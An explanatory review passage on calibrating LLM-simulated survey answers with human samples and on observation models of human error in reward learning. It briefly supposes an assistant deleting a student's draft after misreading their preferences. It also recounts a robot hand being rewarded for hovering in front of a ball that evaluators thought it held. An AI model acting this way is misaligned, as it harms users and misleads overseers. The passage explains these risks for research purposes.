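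A more careful version of the first policy uses past experiments to learn how simulated answers relate to human ones, then applies that relationship to new experiments. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when this gives the right treatment effect. The simulated answers must reflect everything about the treatment that affects people, and their relationship to human answers must stay the same in the new experiment.

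The headline test described earlier comes from this research, by a team at Spotify. Without correction, the simulated effect on clicks was only 39% of the real effect. A linear correction raised this to 48%, and a more flexible machine-learning correction raised it to 68%. The gap remaining after the second correction could be due to chance.

Headlines are a favorable case, though, since the team had thousands of similar experiments to learn from. In a test on artificial data, Persson and colleagues learned a correction from two old treatments and applied it to a new one that affected people in a way the simulated answers didn't capture. The true effect was 0.72, and the corrected estimate was 0.14 too low. Nobody could have detected this problem from the old data. Spotify adds that a correction may stop working when the model's developer updates the model.

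### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers who collect human answers in every study don't have to assume that the model's errors in earlier studies carry over to the new one. The best-known way to do this is prediction-powered inference, which sociologists also call a mixed subjects design. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, trace it to a much older method in survey statistics.

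Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of adults support a policy.

1. The researcher draws 10,000 adults' profiles from census data and simulates an answer for each. In these simulated answers, support is 70%.
2. The researcher asks 500 randomly chosen adults the same question, and 58% support the policy.
3. The researcher simulates answers for those same 500 adults, with the same model and prompt as before. Simulated support is 68%.
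4. For these 500 people, the simulator was therefore 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 from 70 gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

The estimate is 60% and not the 58% that people reported because simulated support was 2 points lower among the 500 than among the 10,000. This suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many people of the kinds who tend to oppose the policy. The method adjusts for that:

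corrected estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average for the 10,000 − simulated average for the 500)

The weight λ controls how much the simulated answers count. With λ = 1, the estimate is 58 + (70 − 68) = 60%, as before. With λ = 0, the simulated answers don't count, and the estimate is 58%.

A simulator that was another 20 points too high for everyone would give 90% and 88%, and the difference would still be 2 points. The simulator's bias therefore cancels, however large it is. The simulator still affects the estimate's precision, meaning how much the estimate would vary from one sample of people to the next.

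The method corrects the average but leaves the simulator unchanged. Subtracting 10 points doesn't show which simulated supporters should have been opponents, so an assistant couldn't use the correction to better predict a particular user's answer.

### How much a simulator is worth

The average of *n* randomly chosen people's answers has a variance of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of individual answers. Simulated answers reduce this because the human sample then only has to estimate the part of people's answers that the simulator fails to predict. With a very large number of simulated answers and the best choice of λ, the variance becomes

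(1 − ρ²) × σ²/*n*.

Here ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the simulated answers for the same people. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) gives the best λ as the covariance of the human and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated ones. If the two are unrelated (ρ = 0), λ is zero and the estimate is just the human average.

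The corrected estimate is as precise as a survey of *n*/(1 − ρ²) people would be. For 500 people, this gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Remaining variance | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 505 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 521 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 667 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 980 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2,632 |

A correlation of 0.2, about the average for the digital twins in Peng's mega-study, is equivalent to adding only about 20 respondents to the sample, while a correlation of 0.7 is equivalent to nearly doubling it. These figures are upper limits. With 10,000 simulated answers and a correlation of 0.7, the combined data are equivalent to about 940 people, and more simulated answers could never raise this above 980.

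Lack of variety is therefore more damaging here than bias. A simulator that overestimates support by 30 points can be very useful if it distinguishes supporters from opponents, but one that gives every person the majority's answer is useless because its two averages are always the same.

A badly chosen weight can make the estimate less precise than it would be without the simulator. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* that if λ = 1 and simulated answers vary as much as human ones, the variance is multiplied by 2(1 − ρ), which is an improvement only if ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.2, the variance rises by 60%, so the 500 people give only as much precision as about 310 would without the simulator.

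The team confirmed this with two experiments on default options, one about organ donation and one about green energy. Each involved 600 people from the mega-study, and GPT-5.4 predicted their choices from their earlier survey answers.

| | Organ donation | Green energy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predictions and choices | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Change in variance with the best weight | −2% | −14% |
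| Change in variance with λ = 1 | +36% | +8% |

Arbour and colleagues also compared each person's real choice with the choice GPT-5.4 predicted for them under the other condition, without correcting the predictions. In the green energy experiment, people's choices differed by 25 percentage points between the conditions, but the uncorrected comparison gave a difference of 20 points in the opposite direction. They recommend including the predictions as a variable in an ordinary regression, which sets their weight automatically.

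Gains in other studies have also been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were no more informative than 11,275 human decisions would have been. Hullman and colleagues expect better models to increase the gain, up to a limit set by people's own inconsistency.

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, one about opinions and one about health. They gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Qwen3 basic facts about each respondent, such as age, education and income. They also tested conventional statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys.

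| | Average gain for opinion questions | Average gain for health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Statistical model trained on earlier years | 7.5% | 12.2% |

The opinion survey had 3,544 respondents, so a gain of 2.8% is equivalent to about 100 more interviews. More capable models with richer profiles might do better. Language models still have the advantage over statistical models on new questions, where there are no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health correlated at 0.44 with the real answers, roughly as well as those of a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers.

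### Experiments and budgets

In an experiment, a simulator's error may differ between conditions. Suppose it overestimates support for a policy by 10 points among people who read nothing and by 16 points among people who read a persuasive message. The simulated effect of the message is then 6 points too large, and subtracting the same correction from both conditions would not change that.

In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) adapt the method to randomized experiments. They correct the simulated answers in each condition using answers from the people assigned to it, and they let the weight differ between conditions because the simulator may predict one better than the other. The estimated average treatment effect remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

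A researcher can also simulate each person's answer under both conditions and use the difference. This doubles the number of predictions but usually makes the estimate more precise. Someone with a high predicted answer in one condition tends to have a high one in the other, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the variation between people.

Van Loon and Kanopka released software that divides a study's budget between human answers and predictions. In their guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), they advise researchers to start with a small pilot study that collects both. The pilot shows how closely the predictions follow people's answers, and the software then calculates the best division for the main study.

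In the guide's example, the budget is $5,000, a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, each simulated under both conditions. The expected standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 0.043, compared with 0.060 if the whole budget is spent on 1,000 people. Reaching 0.043 without simulation would take about 1,900 people.

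In the example's artificial data, predictions correlate with human answers at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. If the correlation were 0.2, splitting the same budget in the best way would be equivalent to adding only about 25 people to a survey that spent it all on human answers. In both cases, nearly all of the money should go to human answers, because predictions are cheap and adding more soon stops helping.

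An unbiased method can still give a wrong answer in any one study. The guide also works through a small artificial experiment in which the true effect is 0.30. The answers of 200 people alone gave an estimate of 0.50. Adding predictions for both conditions changed it to 0.18, which was closer but still 0.12 too low. Hullman and colleagues also raise the practical objection that by the time a researcher has enough human answers to measure the simulator's error reliably, those answers may be sufficient on their own.

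In a survey with many questions, the simulator may predict some answers much better than others, so researchers must also decide how to divide a limited number of human answers among the questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using earlier surveys to predict which questions will be hardest to correct and collecting more human answers for those.

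### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is that the human sample comes from the population of interest, or that the researcher can weight it to match. The simulated profiles must represent the same population. In the earlier example, suppose true support is only 50%, but people who agree to take surveys are more supportive than otherwise similar people who refuse. The simulator's error is then 20 points, but it appears to be 10 when measured against the 500 respondents, so the corrected estimate is still 60%.

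More simulated answers would make this wrong estimate look more precise. Wei and Zhu warn that the method does not correct for people who refuse to take part or whom the survey can't reach. Because polls have low response rates, this limits the method's value to pollsters.

The model also must not have been trained on the answers of the people used to correct it. If it had memorized the 500 answers, its error for those people would be smaller than for everyone else, and the correction would be too small. This condition is easier to meet than the one for replacing people altogether, because the model can still have been trained on other material about the same question. Researchers can use the human sample to measure any errors that result.

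A correction for the whole population doesn't correct each group within it. In the earlier polling example, the simulator was right about the country but wrong by 15 points about each party, so a national correction would change nothing. Correcting each party's figure with answers from its own members would fix both figures and give an assistant the right prior for a Republican user.

Correcting simulated answers is difficult for small groups. If a group is evenly divided and the human sample includes only ten of its members, chance alone will typically move their average by about 16 percentage points, which is as large as many of the errors the researcher is trying to correct.

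Each question also needs its own human answers. Emmenegger and colleagues point out that applying one question's correction to another introduces bias if the simulator's errors differ even slightly between the two questions. Human answers to other questions can still help show how the simulator's scores relate to human ones, for instance that the simulator exaggerates only at the top of the scale. The researcher can first adjust the scores for this pattern and then correct them with human answers to the question being studied.

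A company could use this method to estimate how often its users would give a certain reply five stars, because it can collect real ratings and compare them with the simulated ones. Estimating how often users actually like the reply is harder, because the company can't observe their preferences directly and more ratings alone wouldn't reveal them.

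## Why does learning preferences need a model of how people err?

A company that wants to infer what its users like from their ratings needs an observation model, which is an assumption about how preferences turn into ratings. People sometimes choose the option they like less, so a single choice doesn't settle which of two options someone prefers, and the model has to allow for mistakes. If people make different mistakes from the ones it allows for, the company will infer the wrong preferences.

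### The Boltzmann model

For a choice between two options, A and B, the Boltzmann model gives the probability of choosing A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))).

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards, or how much the person values each option, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, mistakes become rarer. With β = 1, someone whose reward for A is 2 higher than for B chooses A 88% of the time, but only 62% of the time if the difference is 0.5.

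*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reports that this two-option version is still widely used to train language models on human comparisons. The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Comparisons can therefore show that someone prefers A to B, but not whether they like either.

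Jeon and colleagues extend the model to feedback that doesn't look like a choice. The learner lists everything the person could have done instead, then translates each possibility into something the robot could do. The probability of feedback c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every possibility c′),

where r(c) is the reward of the robot behavior that c stands for. They call such feedback a reward-rational choice. For example:

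- In a demonstration, the person shows the robot a route. The alternatives are all the other routes they could have shown.
- In a correction, the person pushes the robot's arm while it is moving. The alternatives are all the other pushes. Each push stands for the robot's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new position.
- In language, the person might say "Do not go over the water". The alternatives are the other things they could have said. Each sentence stands for all the paths that fit it, and its reward is the average of theirs.

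A demonstration often reveals more about a person's preferences than a comparison does, because the person chose it over many more alternatives. But the learner has to infer what those alternatives were. If someone takes the long way round because a door is locked, a learner that assumes the door was open will infer that the person likes the long way.

### A bias the model leaves out

Suppose β is 1 and a person values A at 0.5 less than B. The person also chooses as if the first option they see were worth 1 more than it is. The standard model does not include this order effect.

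| | How often the person chooses A | Value of A minus value of B, according to the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 38% | −0.5 |
| A always first | 62% | +0.5 |
| B always first | 18% | −1.5 |
| Random order | 40% | −0.4 |

If A always comes first, the learner infers that A is better, and more data only increases its confidence. Suppose the learner initially gives +0.5 and −0.5 equal probability. After 100 choices, 62 of them for A, it favors the wrong answer by about 160,000 to 1.

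A learner that accounts for the boost can subtract 1 from +0.5 and recover the correct value of −0.5. An approximate correction may be good enough, since assuming any boost above 0.5 gives the right sign here. But too large a correction can get other people's preferences wrong. Someone who values A at 0.5 *more* than B would choose A 82% of the time when it comes first, and a learner that assumed a boost of 2 would infer that they prefer B. This is a risk with simulators that exaggerate effects, as those in Cui's replication did.

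Randomizing the order gives the right sign even if the learner doesn't know the size of the boost, but it makes the preference look weaker than it is. If the boost were 4, the person would choose A 49% of the time, and the learner would need a great many choices to detect a preference. Analyzing the two orders separately works better. The learner would infer differences of +0.5 and −1.5, so the midpoint gives the preference (−0.5) and half the gap gives the boost (1).

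This works because the researcher can swap the order and because the boost is the same for both options. Many other causes of error, such as a false belief about what an option contains, are harder to cancel out.

### What behavior cannot settle

Subtracting the boost also assumes that the person doesn't care which option comes first. That is clearly true for two drafts on a screen, but someone who sticks with a familiar brand may be biased or may like familiarity, and watching more of their choices won't necessarily show which.

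Even inferring which option a person prefers requires an assumption. In the Boltzmann formula, β and the reward difference appear only as a product, and a negative β means that a person tends to pick what they like less. A person with β = 1 who values A at 0.5 less than B is therefore as likely to choose A as a person with β = −1 who values A at 0.5 more than B. Researchers reasonably assume that β is positive, but they can't infer this from the choices alone.

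This is a small case of a general result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which uses three odd explanations of a person's behavior. To construct them, let the reward function R give 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A rational person who maximizes R, an anti-rational person who minimizes −R, and a person with no preferences who follows a fixed list of actions all behave identically.

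Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't rule these accounts out. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the program for any account that fits the behavior produces that behavior, so the program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that does so. Each of the three accounts adds only a line or two to that shortest program, so all three are about as simple as any account that fits the behavior can be.

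A realistic account of a person's goals and how they pursue them is about as simple as its exact opposite. Reversing both leaves the predicted behavior unchanged and hardly lengthens the program that encodes the account.

These steps have been proven for programming languages that can express the additions briefly. The claim that a realistic account is longer than the three odd ones is only a conjecture. The argument is that a realistic account must specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is wrong, simplicity might rule out the three odd accounts, but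 it still couldn't choose between the realistic account and its opposite.

People may still be able to know what others want, and a learner may not need a complete theory of human error. Even a modest normative assumption may greatly narrow the possible explanations of behavior. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the anti-rational account. Armstrong has since proposed that language models could supply the missing assumptions.

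### How much do errors in the model matter?

No model of people will be perfect, so reward learning is only practical if a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong preferences. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates when data are unlimited. The learner can identify the best course of action only if the person takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. The order effect breaks this condition when A comes first, because the person then chooses B only 38% of the time even though B is better. When the order is random, they choose B 60% of the time, so the learner correctly infers that B is better.

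Ranking every course of action correctly is harder. The learner's model of how the person errs can then be wrong only in the value of β. A wrong β doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies all the rewards by the same factor. But this holds only if one β applies to all of the person's choices. If someone chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home, a learner that assumes a single β will underestimate the strength of their preferences at home.

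*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that an almost perfect model of human behavior can still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person who differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, a case that is unlikely in practice.

They then prove a more encouraging result:

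average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch between the model and the person.

The mismatch measures how much worse the model predicts the person's actions than the person's true probabilities would. The constant c is larger when the actions distinguish more sharply between similar rewards. The main condition is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further doesn't make the action more likely again. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better.

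The order effect meets this condition if the possible rewards lie within a limited range. Each 0.1 of the boost that the learner accounts for brings its estimate 0.1 closer to the truth, but the estimate has the wrong sign until the learner has accounted for half of the boost. A better model therefore reduces the error, but the remaining error may still be harmful.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the learner had to infer where a pilot was trying to land. The ten people who played often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they didn't allow for gravity. A learner that assumed expert flying could mistake the crash site for the target. The team trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the learner a model that combined expert flying with increasing amounts of this imitation. The error in the inferred landing site fell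 as the share of imitation grew. This was an easy test, because each step moved the model directly toward the right answer and the learner had to infer only one number.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong's team assumes the data single out one reward function and uses a measure of error that can treat two reward functions as close even if they rank everything in opposite orders. Using a measure that compares rankings, they prove that a tiny error in predicting behavior can lead to a very large error in the inferred preferences. With β = 1, for instance, an error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse someone who values A at 0.01 more than B, and so chooses A 50.25% of the time, with someone who values A at 0.01 less than B, and so chooses A 49.75% of the time.

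That mistake would do the person little harm, because they hardly care which option they get. A wrong assumption about how people weigh the future can do more harm. Suppose a learner assumes a reward counts for 90% as much if it comes one step later. A gain of 900 now and a loss of 1,000 at the next step then cancel out, so the learner can't tell from behavior whether the pair is part of the person's preferences. If the true figure is 91%, the same pair is a net loss of 10. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand makes it a net loss of 10,000. The learner could therefore attribute a strong dislike to someone who doesn't have it, however close its assumption is to the truth.

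In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct figure to give nearly correct preferences, and Hong's team found this in its simulations. Both results can be right, because Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, while Hong's team considered only a narrow set. A learner that can rule out strange preferences in advance is much safer, as long as it doesn't rule out the true ones. The problem also doesn't arise in a single choice between two chatbot replies, because there is no later step to weigh.

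### Biases that reveal preferences

People's mistakes can also help a learner. A perfectly rational person always chooses A over B, whether they value A more by 0.1 or by 3. A person who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 chooses A 52% of the time in the first case and 95% of the time in the second, so a learner can infer how strongly they prefer A from how often they mistakenly choose B.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that systematic biases can have the same benefit. In one simulation, the learner had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had from how the driver merged into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward function they had, but those who planned three or five steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The table shows the probability that the learner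 typically gave to the correct reward function, calculated from its average score.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability of the correct reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

With four possibilities, 25% is no better than guessing. In small, randomly generated problems, all but one of the tested types of irrationality could also make behavior more informative than perfect rationality.

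These benefits depend on the learner knowing how the person errs. A learner that wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model could do worse than one that ignored the person's behavior. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was better than leaving short-sightedness out of the model.

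This is encouraging for anyone hoping to use a simulator that gets the direction of a bias right but its size wrong. However, these tests used only simulated people, because researchers can check an inferred reward function only if they already know the true one, which they don't for real people.

### Learning the biases from data

Designers could also try to learn people's biases from data rather than list them in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, show why a list is risky. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes people favor short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant could then delete the draft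 so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce how simulated people plan, and then used it to infer those people's rewards. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Learning the biases could be better than assuming the wrong one, but the harm from the neural network's imprecise planning far outweighed this benefit.

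*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids modeling how people plan. It trains a network on examples of behavior paired with known rewards, so that the network learns to infer rewards directly from behavior. The method came close to the highest possible score on Shah's benchmark and also worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations.

The examples are hard to find. Researchers can assign people a goal, as in a game with a known score, but the method works only if people behave the same way when they pursue their own goals. Someone trying to win a game may make different mistakes from someone choosing a career.

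### Changing how people answer

Designers can also keep the observation model and try to make people's answers fit it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these scores, then compared pairs of short paths.

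The standard model assumes that people prefer the path with the higher total score so far. An alternative, the regret model, assumes that they prefer the path with better decisions. Suppose one vehicle collects a coin while driving away from its destination, and another drives straight toward its destination without reaching it. The standard model predicts that people will prefer the first path, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

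The team tried three changes: showing people each path's total or regret, training them to calculate it, and rewording the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (to encourage answers that fit the standard model) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (to encourage answers that fit the regret model).

| Change | Target model | Participants (changed version, control) | Did choices fit the target better? | Did the learner infer better rewards? |
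|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Standard | 39, 42 | Yes | Mostly |
| | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Standard | 10, 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Standard | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Standard | 9, 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9, 9 | Perhaps slightly | Yes |

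Showing people the figures had a clear effect, but it is impractical because the designer would already need to know the reward function. Training worked well in the same game, but in a new game, people trained on regret followed it no more closely than the control group did, probably because the calculation was tiring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that untrained people's choices were already closer to the regret model.

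In another test, using a game that involved chance, a question designed to encourage a third model instead moved people significantly toward the regret model. Most of the groups were also very small, and the team judged the improvement in rewards by comparing graphs rather than with a statistical test.

In the one clear failure, training made people's choices fit the standard model much better, yet the learner inferred worse rewards from them. The researchers attribute this to the model itself, which leaves too much about the rewards undetermined. If different rewards would lead to the same choices, a close fit to the model is not enough to identify the right rewards.

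The approach also assumes that training changes how people answer without changing what they want. That assumption was easy to accept in a game where the researchers had set the scores, but it would be hard to check when people judge a chatbot's replies. A company could train the raters it hires but could rarely train its users, whose everyday requests and corrections are also evidence of what they want.

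## How would a language model serve as the observation model?

Designers could also keep people's answers unchanged and replace the Boltzmann model with a language model that simulates the person. The Boltzmann model uses only the value of each option and a parameter, β, for how reliably the person chooses. Unless someone adjusts β by hand, it makes the same prediction for a person with a free afternoon and a person about to miss a train. A language model can take into account anything the designer can put into words, including how much time the person has.

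### The procedure

Suppose an assistant wants to learn whether a user prefers brief or thorough answers. It could use a simulator as follows:

1. The designer writes down the candidate preferences, "values brevity" and "values thoroughness", and gives each a probability of 50%.
2. The designer describes the situation. The user saw a short answer and a long one, had no reason to doubt either, and had two minutes before a meeting.
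3. The simulator gives the probability of each response under each candidate. It predicts that the user will pick the shorter answer with a probability of 0.9 if they value brevity and 0.6 if they value thoroughness.
4. The user picks the shorter answer. Bayes' rule raises the probability that they value brevity to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.
5. The assistant chooses the next question to ask.

A model that ignored the user's hurry might predict that someone who values thoroughness picks the shorter answer only 10% of the time. Seeing the user pick the shorter answer would then raise the probability that they value brevity to 90%. More data can make this error worse. For example, a user might value thoroughness but always be in a hurry, and pick the shorter answer in six out of ten choices.

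| | Probability of brevity after one short pick | Probability of brevity after six short picks and four long ones |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator that knows about the hurry | 60% | 4% |
| Model that ignores the hurry | 90% | 99% |

Someone in a hurry picks the longer answer 40% of the time if they value thoroughness, but only 10% of the time if they value brevity. If a hurried person who values thoroughness picks the longer answer in four of ten choices, a learner that accounts for the hurry gives those four picks more weight than the six short ones. If the learner instead weighs every pick equally, it becomes almost certain that the person values brevity, which is wrong.

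It will often be unclear to the assistant whether the user is in a hurry. If both possibilities are equally likely, a user who values thoroughness would pick the shorter answer 35% of the time on average, and seeing the user pick it once would raise the probability that they value brevity to 72%.

### Candidates and situations

Designers can express candidate preferences as words or as numbers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses numbers, giving each user four hidden weights, one for each feature of a flight. A flight's value is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. A program can use the weights to score any flight, but a simulator may need them in words, such as "cares much more about price than about comfort". Words can describe almost any preference, but a machine that has to act on "values thoroughness" still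 needs a way to score how thorough an answer is.

The designer can also have a language model propose the candidates. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) does this for a route planner. The user describes the drive they want, and the language model turns the description into weights on ten concepts, including speed, safety and scenery. Sampling several answers to the same prompt gives a varied set of candidates, and this worked better in both of the paper's tests than asking the model for a range for each weight.

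Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates on the list, even if the right one is missing. Suppose the user mainly wants plain language, and the shorter answers happen to be plainer. An assistant that considers only brevity and thoroughness will become sure that the user wants brevity, and will then give short answers full of jargon. A partial safeguard is to add a candidate called "something else", under which every response is equally likely. If its probability keeps rising, the list probably needs more candidates.

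The description of the situation should cover what the person saw and knew, which may differ from the information the assistant has. It should also make clear that the circumstances don't depend on the preference. Otherwise, the language model may simulate a different kind of person, just as GPT-4o-mini simulated a different shopping trip when given a higher price.

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) describe another mistake that an assistant working alongside a person can make. If the assistant has done nothing so far and treats its own inaction as evidence about their shared plan, it may conclude that the person's goal needs no help. It should treat its own actions as part of the situation and learn only from the person's actions.

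### Probabilities and questions

When the user picks from fixed options, the designer can read the simulator's probability for each one, ask it to state the probabilities, or sample many responses and count them. Counting can miss rare responses. One with a true probability of 5% has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 samples, and a count of zero would rule out a candidate forever. With two options, adding one to each count avoids this by turning 0 out of 20 into 1 out of 22, or about 5%.

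Free text is harder. Any particular sentence is very unlikely, so only the ratio of its probabilities under different candidate preferences matters, and small errors in that ratio multiply from word to word. If the simulator makes each word of a 50-word message 2% more likely under one candidate, for reasons unrelated to the preference, the odds shift toward that candidate by a factor of 2.7.

*QuickLAP* (2025) avoids this problem by not modeling the wording. When someone corrects a robot by hand and comments on what it did wrong, a language model identifies which features the comment is about and estimates how far to shift their weights and how confident to be in that shift. The system combines this estimate with the physical correction using Bayes' rule.

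Ordinary code can do the updating, but multiplying the probabilities of several choices assumes that the choices are independent given the preference and the situation. If the user always clicks the left-hand answer out of habit, ten choices reveal little more about the preference than one. Showing the simulator the earlier choices would help it account for the habit, although Centaur's critics found that a model can then rely too much on those choices.

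The assistant should next ask the question it expects to learn the most from. With the probabilities in the example, a choice made in a hurry provides 0.09 bits of information on average, while one made with time to spare provides 0.53 bits, so it may be best to wait until after the meeting to ask.

Mahmud and colleagues use a simpler rule. For each candidate, they subtract the probability of the more likely answer from 1, and choose the question with the highest average. This favors questions whose answers are hard to predict, including questions that compare two nearly identical routes, even though the answers to those are useless. Their simulated users could answer 64% of questions chosen at random but only 43% of those the rule ranked highest. When a language model searched the top-ranked questions for one the user could answer, the figure rose to 58%.

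Choosing questions well can also improve the ordinary reward models behind chatbots. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), a reward model trained on the comparisons where its predictions were least certain was 14% more accurate than one trained in the standard way. Each training run used only 1,400 comparisons.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that, after each choice, shows the person what it would infer in plain sentences and lets them confirm or correct each one. It then uses the corrections as a prior when it fits the preferences. The hurried user could reject "You prefer shorter answers" even if the system had no information about the meeting. But this user doesn't have time to check a list of inferences.

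### What human text can add

The simulator's prediction that hurried people often settle for less than they want is a normative assumption. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that such assumptions can't be inferred from behavior alone, and Armstrong argues that language models can get them from human text.

Armstrong was responding to an objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue. Russell thought it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov had been trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agreed, but he had tried to lose to his young daughter and had sometimes won anyway, because she missed the chances he gave her. The context distinguishes the two cases, so an observer has to know what a public match for $700,000 means to people and what a game with a child means.

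Armstrong tested whether GPT-3 would use context to infer what a person wants. He described Kasparov making a weak move against Deep Blue and asked whether Kasparov wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, whom he wanted to encourage, GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoyment than about winning. These were easy questions, and Armstrong tried only a few others, so the test shows that a language model has some of the right assumptions but doesn't show how reliable they are.

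Bayes' rule helps show what the text contributes. Suppose a player makes a weak move 10% of the time when trying to win and 40% of the time when trying to lose. If the probability that Kasparov wants to lose is 1% in the prize match and 70% against his daughter, the same weak move raises that probability to about 4% in the first game and 90% in the second. The difference comes from the prior, so a language model may be as useful for judging what people are likely to want in a situation as for predicting what they will do.

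Armstrong asked GPT-3 for the goal directly, while in the procedure above the model predicts how someone with a given goal would behave. People rarely write down exactly why they did something, so a language model may have learned more about behavior than about goals. Predictions of behavior are also easier to check, because a researcher can assign people a goal and see what they do. But asking for the goal directly can produce one that the designer never thought to list.

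Armstrong also warns that the model works only with descriptions, so a machine could write sensibly about "human flourishing" without connecting the words to the same things in the world as people do. Armstrong further warns that people haven't settled what such words mean in situations that have never arisen, and a machine would have to extend their meanings to those situations as people would.

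### Modeling what the person believed

Unlike the hurried user, some people give misleading feedback because they are wrong about what they are judging. In one early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball because they thought it was holding it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the learner should treat the approval as feedback on what the evaluator believed had happened. The approval would then count in favor of grasping the ball, not hovering in front of it.

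They describe behavior by its features and assume that a person gives each feature a weight:

- true value = the sum of (actual strength of each feature × its weight)
- feedback = the sum of (strength the person believes each feature has × its weight)

A human belief model specifies the features, their actual strengths and their believed strengths. A learner with this model can work out the weights from the feedback and use them to calculate the true value of any behavior. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories.

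| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

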